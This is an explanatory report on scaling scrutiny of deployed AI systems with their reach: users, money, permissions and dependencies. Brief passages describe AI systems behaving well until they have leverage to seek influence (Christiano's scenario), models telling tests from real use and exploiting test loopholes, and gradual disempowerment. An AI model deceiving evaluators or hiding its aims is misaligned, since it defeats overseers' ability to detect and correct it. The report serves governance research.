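# Oversight that escalates with an AI system's reach after deployment

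## The question and the terms it needs

Escalating oversight means that people check an AI system more closely as it comes to affect more of the world after its release. Under most current safety rules for advanced AI, developers and regulators decide how much care a model needs based on what it can do in tests before launch or how much computing went into its training. Escalating oversight also considers the users, money, access rights and dependants that the system has gained since launch.

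Suppose a hobbyist connects a model to a chat window, and a few dozen friends ask it about recipes and train times. Two years later, a company has built a purchasing agent on the same model, without retraining it, and several thousand firms let the agent compare suppliers, place orders and pay invoices from their accounts. An evaluator who repeats the original capability tests will get roughly the same scores. But a fault that once sent a friend to the wrong train platform could now send thousands of payments to the wrong supplier in a morning. Real companies usually switch to newer models as they grow, but this example holds the model fixed to isolate the effect of the change in setting. Should the model be checked more closely in the second setting than in the first, and if so, who should do the checking and when should it start?

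### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is different from an AI system, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

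The distinction between a model and the system built on it can decide who is responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour, so testing the model alone would not have settled the case.

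A deployed system is one in use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) rightly includes systems that an organisation runs only for itself, since a bank's internal agent may have no outside users and still move a great deal of money.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, whereas a plain chatbot only replies in text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that an agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot often causes it through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code the chatbot wrote. There is no sharp line between the two. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. Agency rises with the difficulty of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the surroundings it can handle,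 its ability to adapt, and how long it can go without human help.

In their running example, a user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Several parties could have prevented this. The model's developer could have trained it better, the deployer (the company that builds and operates the system on top of the model) could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have refused to give the assistant purchasing authority, and the airline could have required a human's consent. In the purchasing case above, the company that built the agent is the deployer and the client firms are the users. The model's developer may be a third party that knows little about what either of them is doing.

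### How oversight before launch works

Capability means what a model can do in tests, regardless of who uses it. Developers measure it with evaluations, which range from exam questions and programming tasks to red-teaming, where people deliberately look for dangerous or unintended behaviour. A company's safety framework sets out how it will act on the results. The company names an ability that would make severe harm more likely, describes the level at which that ability would become worrying (the capability threshold), and tests its models for it. When a model reaches the threshold, the company adds protections against misuse and theft of the model, and if those protections are not ready, it holds the model back.

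The evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with such documents in the December 2025 update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine of the documents set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. One of Anthropic's thresholds at that time was the ability to significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nine of the documents also specified when to test, and these schedules typically include tests after launch, so the name "pre-deployment oversight" is slightly unfair. But the later tests still measure what the model can do, and that has not changed for the purchasing agent's model.

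Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a cruder measure, but a developer can calculate it before running any tests. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts stricter duties on its provider. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses this rule alongside company frameworks based directly on capability. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) puts it. Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept this limitation. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, call compute an excellent first filter for deciding which models a policy covers, and recommend pairing it with capability evaluations.

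Good testing before deployment has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that many established methods suit agents badly, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. Chan and colleagues observe that testing before deployment does not account for what deployers and users do later, such as retraining the model on new data or connecting it to outside services.

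Evaluators can close part of that gap by attaching tools to the model before they test it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for this. An evaluator could give the hobbyist's model a mock bank account and see what it buys. But evaluators can't know before launch how many firms will sign up or how much money they will commit to the agent.

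### Reach and its four parts

Reach is the name for that missing quantity: what a deployed system can affect, counted in users, money, permissions and dependencies.

Users are the people and organisations that use the system: a few dozen friends in the first setting and several thousand firms in the second. Some writers use "reach" to mean only the number of users.

Money covers what the system can spend, price or give away. Anthropic once had its model Claude run an office vending machine and let it stock the goods and set the prices. Gardhouse and colleagues report that an improved version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The small size of the shop kept these losses low.

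A permission is an access right that lets an agent read, change, spend or run something. For example, an agent with permission to send email in a user's name can make commitments on the user's behalf, even though granting that permission costs nothing and adds no users.

A dependency is a person, firm or system that would be harmed if the AI system failed or its operator withdrew it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a society that comes to rely on agents to provide government services or run essential infrastructure. Dependencies and users only partly overlap. A supplier waiting for the purchasing agent's payment depends on the agent without having used it, while a client firm that could return to its old software in an afternoon hardly depends on it.

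The four can vary independently. A chatbot may have millions of users and no permissions, while an agent at an electricity company may have one user and dangerous permissions. This makes reach hard to express as a single number, and the existing literature is not much help. Bengio and colleagues list "reach" among the factors that determine risk tiers for general-purpose AI, along with capabilities, impact and compute, but their long glossary has no entry for it.

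### Scrutiny and permission

Scrutiny means checking a system through logs, reports, audits, live monitoring and outside review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing actions afterward, watching and intervening while an action is under way, and monitoring the system continuously. Reviewing a payment afterward is too late if nobody can reverse it.

Permission is what a system may do, and scrutiny is how much people check what it does. The two are separate settings, so a deployer can increase both at once. It might, for instance, raise the purchasing agent's payment limit from €500 to €5,000 and, in the same week, start sending a sample of its payments to an outside auditor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction using the terms authorisation and oversight. Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts within a mandate from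 whoever it works for, and oversight means keeping its activity visible so that the people responsible can understand it and step in.

Checking an agent and limiting what it may do alone are not fully separate. A rule that a human must approve every payment above a certain sum does both. Approval rules are the most disruptive way to increase scrutiny for the user, because work stops until a human responds, whereas an audit of last month's payments does not delay the work.

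Escalating oversight means that scrutiny increases as a system's reach grows. In practice, someone must measure reach, and the scheme needs a trigger, which is the measured level or event at which extra scrutiny begins. It also needs a list of the extra checks, a rule about whether reach may keep growing while those checks catch up, and a way to reduce scrutiny when reach shrinks. Permissions may rise, fall or stay the same as scrutiny changes.

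### Rival bases for oversight

Reach is one of several possible grounds for deciding which systems deserve close attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, sorts regulatory thresholds by whether they concern the developer, the cost of development, the model or its impact, and gives the number of commercial users as an example of impact. Five grounds matter for this report.

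Oversight is usually tied to capability, whether evaluators measure it or regulators estimate it from compute. The best argument for this is that some abilities are dangerous at any scale. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, one user is enough to do terrible harm, and checks triggered by growth in use would come too late. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group judged training compute perhaps the most attractive threshold for policymakers.

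A regulator can instead base duties on the developer's revenue. California's law on frontier AI reserves some duties for a "large frontier developer", which the California Department of Technology's page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines as one that, together with its affiliates, has annual gross revenue above $500 million. This test is simple to apply, but it can miss a highly capable agent from a small company. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

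The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use, except in its rules for general-purpose models. Most of the Act's duties apply to systems whose intended use is "high-risk", such as work in education or the administration of justice, though lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Sorting by use makes sense for a tool that grades exams, but it is difficult for a general-purpose agent, because the provider may not know what customers will do with it.

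The case for tying oversight to reach starts from that difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and that these risks can grow under the EU AI Act without a matching increase in duties. But reach alone is a poor guide to danger, since a spelling checker with a hundred million users has wide reach and poses little danger.

Finally, oversight can depend on an agent's track record. Supervisors can relax approval requirements once an agent has shown itself reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default" (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). This conflicts directly with escalating oversight, because after two years without problems the purchasing agent's record would justify lighter supervision even though its reach would justify heavier supervision.

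That conflict is less severe if permission and scrutiny are treated separately, because a good record might justify fewer approvals while growth justifies more auditing. But somebody still has to decide whether two clean years with fifty client firms are much evidence of how the third will go with five thousand. The other bases can also be used together. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to examine, and reach to decide how closely to follow the systems that companies build on them.

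Escalating oversight draws on three existing practices. In staged release, a developer makes a system available in steps and reviews the results of each step before taking the next. In financial designation, an authority formally places a firm under stricter rules because its failure would damage the wider system, as regulators do with the largest banks. Platforms use trust tiers, which give an application or its developer more access after checks or a record of good conduct. Discord, for example, reviews applications that have spread widely across its servers.

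Staged release provides the steps, designation provides the formal trigger and the heavier duties, and trust tiers tie access to checks. No adopted regime combines these features for AI systems while measuring all four parts of reach and providing a way to reduce oversight again. Most of the evidence on the question comes from efforts to solve a somewhat different problem.

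## Why risk can grow while the model stays the same

The case for escalating oversight starts from a multiplication. Expected harm is the average damage to plan for over some period, and for a deployed system it is roughly:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of serious failure per use × severity of a failure

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates the last two terms with a model that gives medical advice. If the advice is wrong in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, each consultation has an expected cost of $5,000. Testing before launch does not reveal the first term, the number of consultations.

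If an agent fails seriously once in a million tasks, then at 10,000 tasks a day it will fail seriously once every hundred days on average. At 100 million tasks a day, the same model will average 100 serious failures a day.

More users mean more uses. Access to more money raises severity, since an agent with a €5,000 payment limit can lose ten times as much on one bad order as an agent with a €500 limit. Broader permissions also raise severity, and they can make a serious failure more likely, because a mistake that once produced only a silly reply may now delete a file. Dependence on the system raises severity more slowly. A client firm that has let its purchasing staff go can't work around an outage, so the same outage costs it more than it would have a year earlier. Expected harm is the number of uses times the chance of failure times the loss per failure, so if the chance of failure stays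 the same, ten times the uses and ten times the loss per failure make a hundred times the expected harm.

The chance of failure per use also depends on who sets the system up. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision the firm had probably not made consciously. A vendor's evaluators specify a task precisely, while a busy owner may describe the job in a sentence. The failure rate could therefore rise as an agent spreads from enthusiasts to people who give it less thought. It could also fall, since a deployer with thousands of clients hears about faults sooner and can afford more engineers to fix them.

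The benefits grow with use as well, so if the purchasing agent is worth having at 10,000 tasks a day, it is worth having at 100 million. Closer checks can still become worthwhile as use grows, even if no single task becomes more dangerous, because many checks cost about the same however widely people use the system. Suppose an annual audit costs €100,000 and halves the failure rate, and each failure costs €1,000. At 10,000 tasks a day the agent fails three or four times a year, so the audit saves less than €2,000. At 100 million tasks a day it fails 36,500 times a year, and the same audit saves about €18 million. I think this is the plainest argument for tying scrutiny to reach. It supports audits and better test suites much more than it supports human approval of every payment, because the cost of approvals rises with each payment.

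### Failures that arrive together

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a purchasing agent that has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year. If the breakdowns are independent, about 10 firms will have one each year, and more than 25 would be very unlikely. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same agent, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it surfaces. On average, no firm will have a breakdown in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 will have one in the remaining year.

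The expected number of failures is 10 a year in both cases, but the harm is probably not the same. Suppliers can wait or borrow if ten firms can't pay them, but if a thousand can't pay in the same week, some suppliers may go bankrupt, and there won't be enough engineers to help everyone at once. The multiplication above understates the danger in such cases unless the severity it uses rises with the number of simultaneous failures. But a provider can repair a shared flaw for all 1,000 firms with one update if it finds the flaw in time.

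Researchers call this kind of shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that it can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get identical rankings, and the firm that chooses second has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second. An independent ranking of the remaining candidates can be worth more to that firm than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

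Kleinberg and Raghavan show that two firms can each rationally switch from human evaluators to a more accurate algorithm and both end up worse off. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy. An algorithm close enough to perfect would still leave both firms better off than human evaluators would.

Evidence on language models suggests that firms can be exposed to the same faults even when they buy from different vendors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *The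 Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. GPT-4o is an old model, but the finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect newer models' errors to be less correlated. A regulator who counts each vendor's users separately may therefore undercount the firms exposed to a common fault.

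Correlated errors could leave more job applicants without any interviews. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, compared with around 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen language model. The gap would be smaller if the comparison were with competent recruiters, who would also agree with each other to some extent.

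*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) looked for the source of the agreement by comparing ten open models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to instructions. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all the models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the new agreement was probably about skills and degrees, as an employer would want. But eight of the ten models also became less likely to call back older applicants. An auditor who examined only one model would have found a fairly small bias and could not have seen that other models shared it.

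Other results point the other way. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measured how often several systems fail the same individual, relative to a base rate, and unexpectedly found that sharing a foundation model does not always make this worse. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture helps applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more choice about where to work. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the same work shows that outcomes become more variable for high-risk individuals. These studies concern quiz answers, forecasts and job applications, and none measured how often agents with payment authority fail on the same day. I take them as good evidence that models share weaknesses, but only weak evidence about how large a simultaneous failure would be.

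### Capability gains without a new model

So far we have treated the model's abilities as fixed. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that this is increasingly unrealistic. They use "non-model gains" to mean improvements in a system's abilities that do not come from a better base model.

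One source of such gains is extra computing power during use, which lets a model reason for longer or try many answers in parallel. Goemans and colleagues call this inference gain. They cite a technique that raised a small Qwen model to the level of o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Evaluators can test a model with only a limited amount of computing power, so a user who later applies more may get abilities that the evaluators never saw. Extra computing power also narrows the gap between a company's best closed model and models that anyone can download, for which safeguards are harder to maintain.

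An AI system can gain capabilities from tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds, which are software that guides a model through a task or coordinates several copies of it. For example, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Scaffolds cost little to build compared with training a model, and published designs spread freely. A developer cannot test every scaffold before launch. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on frontier models don't significantly extend what the models can do, so the risk from scaffolds doesn't justify treating every product, such as a language-learning app, as a frontier system.

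Asset gain occurs when someone gives a model something the testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Testers can't easily estimate such a gain without access to the assets. Few organisations have such assets, so this problem is narrower than the other two.

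These gains are increases in capability rather than reach, but reach can help produce them, because money buys computing and permissions give access to tools and data. If a client connects the purchasing agent to its full accounts database and lets it spend ten times as much computing on each negotiation, the client may have a more capable system than anyone evaluated. Evaluators could at least use a record of new permissions to decide when to test again. Goemans and colleagues expect further trouble from robots and from models that keep learning after release, since such models could come to differ from the versions that passed the tests.

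Their last category, diffusion, depends directly on reach. It covers the combined effects of many systems in wide use, including monoculture and cascading failures, such as agents in a financial market reacting to one another's mistakes. Better testing of a single model won't reveal these effects, because they don't exist until many copies are in use. Goemans and colleagues offer the least help in predicting diffusion, and they say that even a present-day baseline is difficult to establish. Their position paper relies mainly on examples, so it shows that abilities can grow after testing but not how often they grow enough to matter.

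### Acting before a technology is entrenched

Testing before launch misses a lot, but waiting to see what happens in use can make harms harder to correct. David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still change a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes Collingridge more fully, including his description of control as "difficult, and not rarely impossible".

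Escalating oversight is meant to avoid both problems by adding checks as evidence accumulates. Whether it succeeds depends heavily on where the trigger is set. When the purchasing agent has fifty client firms, the deployer can probably withdraw a faulty feature over a weekend. By the time it has five thousand, some clients will have closed their purchasing departments and some suppliers will have rebuilt their invoicing around the agent. Auditors who find a serious flaw at that point may have to let the agent keep running while somebody repairs it.

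Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping other options open, making performance less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect these remedies. Collingridge also held that a system of many small units leaves more room for choice than dependence on a few very large ones. Clients of the purchasing agent could, for example, keep a working alternative and the ability to export their records. These measures preserve the ability to withdraw the agent, which auditing alone does not. The dilemma is therefore at least as strong a reason to limit dependence early as it is to increase scrutiny.

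Software is easier to change than a motorway because a provider can replace every hosted copy of a model in a day. But replacing staff whom a client has dismissed would take longer, and the provider may be unable to recall a model that users have downloaded.

### Influence that accumulates

Some writers take the argument about dependence much further and suggest that humanity could lose control without any sudden leap in what AI can do. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems get very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and less good at pursuing what people wanted those measures to stand for. People patch the measures until society becomes too complicated for them to keep up.

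In the second part of Christiano's account, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They first gain it by being useful and looking harmless, and they behave well until they have enough leverage to stop. Eventually society depends so much on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together, and then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off the collapse. Christiano adds that successfully correcting small failures may leave people without a medium-sized warning, which is a problem for anyone designing oversight.

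His story depends on reasonably broad deployment, which he concedes becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. If progress is fast enough, the same basic problems would occur inside an AI laboratory. The dangerous system might then have hardly any outside users, so a trigger based on user numbers would never fire.

Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have worn away trust and economic stability. The blackouts lead to market crashes and unrest, and governments are too weakened to respond together. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI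 development and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk.

Such a process may be too complex to track. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity of her account is an advantage because it reflects how the world works. I find this only half convincing, because a realistic account can still be useless to a regulator who has to decide when to act, and she leaves the critical thresholds to later work.

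Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human labour and cooperation. If AI replaces that labour, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to influence policy and culture. Fixing one part of this system may weaken another. For instance, if the state supports everyone who has lost work, people become more dependent on a state that has less need of them.

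None of this requires an AI system to malfunction. Each purchasing agent could do exactly what its owner asked while people lost control of purchasing as a whole, and an auditor checking the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. A thousand agents of modest reach could have the same effect as one enormous agent without any of them reaching the threshold for more oversight. This is a much stronger reason to track AI's total influence than to impose stricter checks on individual large systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They also expect limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

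Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and that the resulting conflict could slow or redirect the spread of AI. This objection is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that countries which held back would lose ground to those that did not. But they assert that resistance would be weak more than they demonstrate it. Jedlička's objection makes me less confident that events would move steadily towards disaster, though it does not affect the simpler point that dependence makes failures more harmful.

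### When one user is enough

The most serious objection to this argument is that capability matters more than reach for catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon, because one user is enough. The multiplication from the start of the section supports this. Suppose each use of a dangerous model carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe costing €1 trillion. The expected harm is €1,000 per use. If a purchasing agent fails once in a million tasks, at €10,000 a failure, its expected harm is one cent per task, so it would take 100,000 tasks to match one use of the dangerous model. These figures are invented, but real severity varies at least as widely. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

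More users raise the chance that one of them is malicious. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, a service with 1,000 randomly drawn users has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, and a service with a million users has about a 63% chance. But attackers don't choose a service at random. Someone who wants a weapon will look for a model that can help, even if it has few users, or try to steal it. A developer therefore needs to test whether the model can help build weapons, and protect it, before anyone uses it.

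Defenders of escalating oversight can accept all of this and say that reach should supplement capability as a basis for scrutiny. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that under their own proposals, model-level governance should be "complemented rather than replaced". They consider the objection that the base model still limits what any tool or scaffold can achieve, and grant that many of the best-known gains came from models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results. Applied to reach, their position would mean that a system's capability sets a minimum level of scrutiny, however few users it has, and that scrutiny increases as its reach grows.

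I think that reply is right but incomplete. A regulator can learn little from a capability test about the risk of a thousand firms failing together, or from a user count about the risk of bioweapons. But "supplement" doesn't help a regulator with twenty auditors decide how many to assign to a widely used payment agent and how many to a little-known model with worrying test results. The multiplication would settle this if anyone knew the probabilities, but nobody knows them for the worst outcomes.

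Combining the developer's original tests with triggers based on reach also leaves a gap. Suppose a small team builds a scaffold that gives an ordinary model a dangerous ability after launch, and shares it with a dozen people. The original tests would have missed the ability, and a dozen users would be far too few to set off any plausible trigger. Someone would have to look for new scaffolds and test them, however few people used them.

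## How to measure reach

The most detailed proposal for measuring reach counts only users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues wrote it, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the Commission does not necessarily share their views. The EU's AI Act names reach as one source of systemic risk, and they wanted a figure that a regulator could obtain every month. No comparable scheme exists for money, permissions or dependencies, though methods from security and software engineering cover parts of them.

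### Users

Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it an input that it responds to. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send the model requests, but not people who only read an AI-written article. If those readers counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the figure would no longer distinguish one model from another.

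Their basic metric is the number of registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a time T. They suggest a month for T and a value of N above one, so that casual users count but people who try a model only once don't. Suppose N is three. If two million people send a model one or two questions in March and another million send ten each, its reach for March is one million. If a website doesn't require registration, the provider would count internet addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

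Many companies connect to a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can count the accounts that make more than N requests, but one account may belong to an app with a million users of its own, so this can greatly undercount users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore make the app's operator report as well, by defining a provider as anyone who makes a model available to users, whether or not they trained it. The app then counts once as an API account and again as a million users, and a person who uses the same model through two services also counts twice. Röttger and colleagues consider the effect negligible but give no data to support that.

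The proposal has two thresholds. For the first, each provider would add up the users of all its general-purpose models. Only providers above the threshold, probably in the thousands, would have to send the regulator monthly figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of providers to exceed it. The regulator would then add up each model's figures across providers. If the sum exceeded a second threshold, probably in the millions, reach would count as a factor in the model's systemic risk. Nobody yet has the data to set either threshold well, so Röttger and colleagues propose collecting reports for several months before attaching any duties to them.

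The study rejects public substitutes such as download counts, GitHub stars and search volume, because none of them shows how many people used a model last month, how many of those people live in the EU, or when use has fallen again. Survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answers them, and a representative monthly survey in every member state would be expensive. The scheme therefore depends on accurate reporting by providers, and the study leaves open whether the AI Act lets a regulator demand the reports.

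Counting users by model also resets the count to zero with each new version, even if the provider moves all its users across overnight. A regulator who wants to follow a deployed system as it grows would do better to count the product's users and record which models it runs on.

Röttger and colleagues are concerned with bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political view, or towards American cultural norms, may have little effect on any one conversation but could shift opinion across millions. They consider such risks less severe than those from frontier capability but more pervasive, because they arise from ordinary use and are "almost certainly materialising right now". This is plausible, but their examples describe what a biased model could do, and they offer no measurements of changed opinions. They also set aside models used in critical settings such as finance and healthcare,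 which they treat as a separate meaning of reach. This leaves out a lot, as the example of the purchasing agent shows. If each client firm counts as one user, the agent would need 200 times its current 5,000 clients to reach even a trigger of one million.

### Money

Three figures describe an agent's financial reach: the balance it can draw on, the amount it pays out each day, and the largest payment it can make without approval. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent can draw on €2 million, pays out €60,000 on a normal day, and needs human approval for any payment above €5,000. One misread invoice can cost the firm up to €5,000. A fault that sends every payment to the wrong account costs €60,000 a day until somebody notices. An attacker who takes control of the agent could empty the account with 400 payments of €5,000, none of which needs approval. Unless the firm also capped the daily total,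 a regulator who recorded only the approval limit would greatly underestimate how much the firm could lose.

The deployer or the client knows the approval limits, and the client's bank knows the balance and the payments. The bank may not know whether a person or an agent ordered a payment, so it can't necessarily work out how much money agents move.

The closest public evidence of how much money agents move is a count of payment tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched public repositories for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This is good evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to pay. But the count doesn't measure the amount paid, because one server might handle a few test transactions and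 another a company's whole payroll, and an agent that controls a web browser can pay through an ordinary checkout page without any payment tool. Stein suggests that financial authorities next track agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated agents are in particular markets or hours, and how correlated their actions are.

### Permissions

A deployer can start by listing what each agent is allowed to read, write, spend, run and create. An agent with read access can expose secrets, and one with write access can corrupt records. An agent that can run code may also be able to read, write and spend if its machine stores the necessary passwords. An agent that can create other agents can give each of them whatever permissions it is able to pass on. The list also has to name the resource each permission covers, since writing to a folder of drafts is very different from writing to the payroll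 database.

Published tools give a rough idea of how permissions are changing. Stein collected 177,436 tools and used a language model to sort them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which change something outside the agent). Human checkers agreed with 81% of the classifications they reviewed. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. But Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers that provide the tools to download records, and a download doesn't show whether an agent used the tool or what the firm allowed the agent to do.

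Even a perfect list would miss what an agent can affect indirectly. Suppose a reporting agent can write only to one shared folder, and a payment agent reads its instructions from that folder. A fault in the reporting agent can then send money to the wrong place, even though that agent has no permission to spend. To find such routes, an auditor can draw a graph of every agent and resource, with an arrow from each agent to whatever it can write to and from each resource to every agent that reads it. The arrows from the reporting agent lead through the shared folder to the payment agent and then to the bank account. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes a similar measure from earlier security research, which defines the scope of an action's impact as every resource that whoever takes the action can reach in a permission graph.

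*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) turns this idea into a score. An agent's "effective autonomy" is the set of actions it may take itself plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts messages as influence in both directions, because an agent that receives a task can slip instructions into its reply.

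To keep the graph manageable, Parisel draws an arrow between two agents only if their permissions are far enough apart in the company. The company is a tree that branches into divisions, departments and teams, and the distance between two resources depends on where their branches meet. In the worked example, finance and engineering are 1/8 apart, while two resources in the same finance team are 1/128 apart. The score is this distance times a multiplier of up to 2, which raises the score for sensitive resources. One agent in the example can write wire transfers and write to a queue of signing authorisations. A second agent reads that queue and has access to engineering's list of software to be released. Their score is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, which just meets the threshold Parisel chose, so they get an arrow. A link whose permissions are all within one finance team scores only 0.014 and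 gets no arrow, even though one agent reads what the other writes.

The score measures how far influence could spread across a company, not how much damage it would do. The distance between two actions on the same database is zero, even if one reads a record and the other overwrites it. An auditor who relied on the score alone could miss a fraud carried out entirely within the finance team. Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that deserve review, and it suits that purpose.

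A computer could quickly make the comparisons for a company with 1,000 agents and 50 permissions each, since there would be at most about 2.5 billion. An accurate list of permissions is harder to get. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare describes how someone with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who has no such access. The colleague could then get the records through the agent. An auditor would therefore need to know who uses each agent as well as what it may open. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) make the general point for banks that individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions nobody authorised.

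A company can draw the whole graph only if it governs every agent in the graph. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes that situation from platforms where several organisations share rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. The purchasing agent deals with suppliers' systems, so its deployer could map the routes inside its own software, and perhaps inside its clients' accounts, but not what happens after an order reaches a supplier.

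### Dependencies

Software engineers have measured dependence for years, because programs openly declare which other programs they need. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) studied npm, a registry of reusable JavaScript packages, and defined a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or through a chain of others. Indirect dependents can far outnumber direct ones. *On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (2017) found that npm packages had at most 22,750 direct dependents, but up to 121,600 when indirect ones were included.

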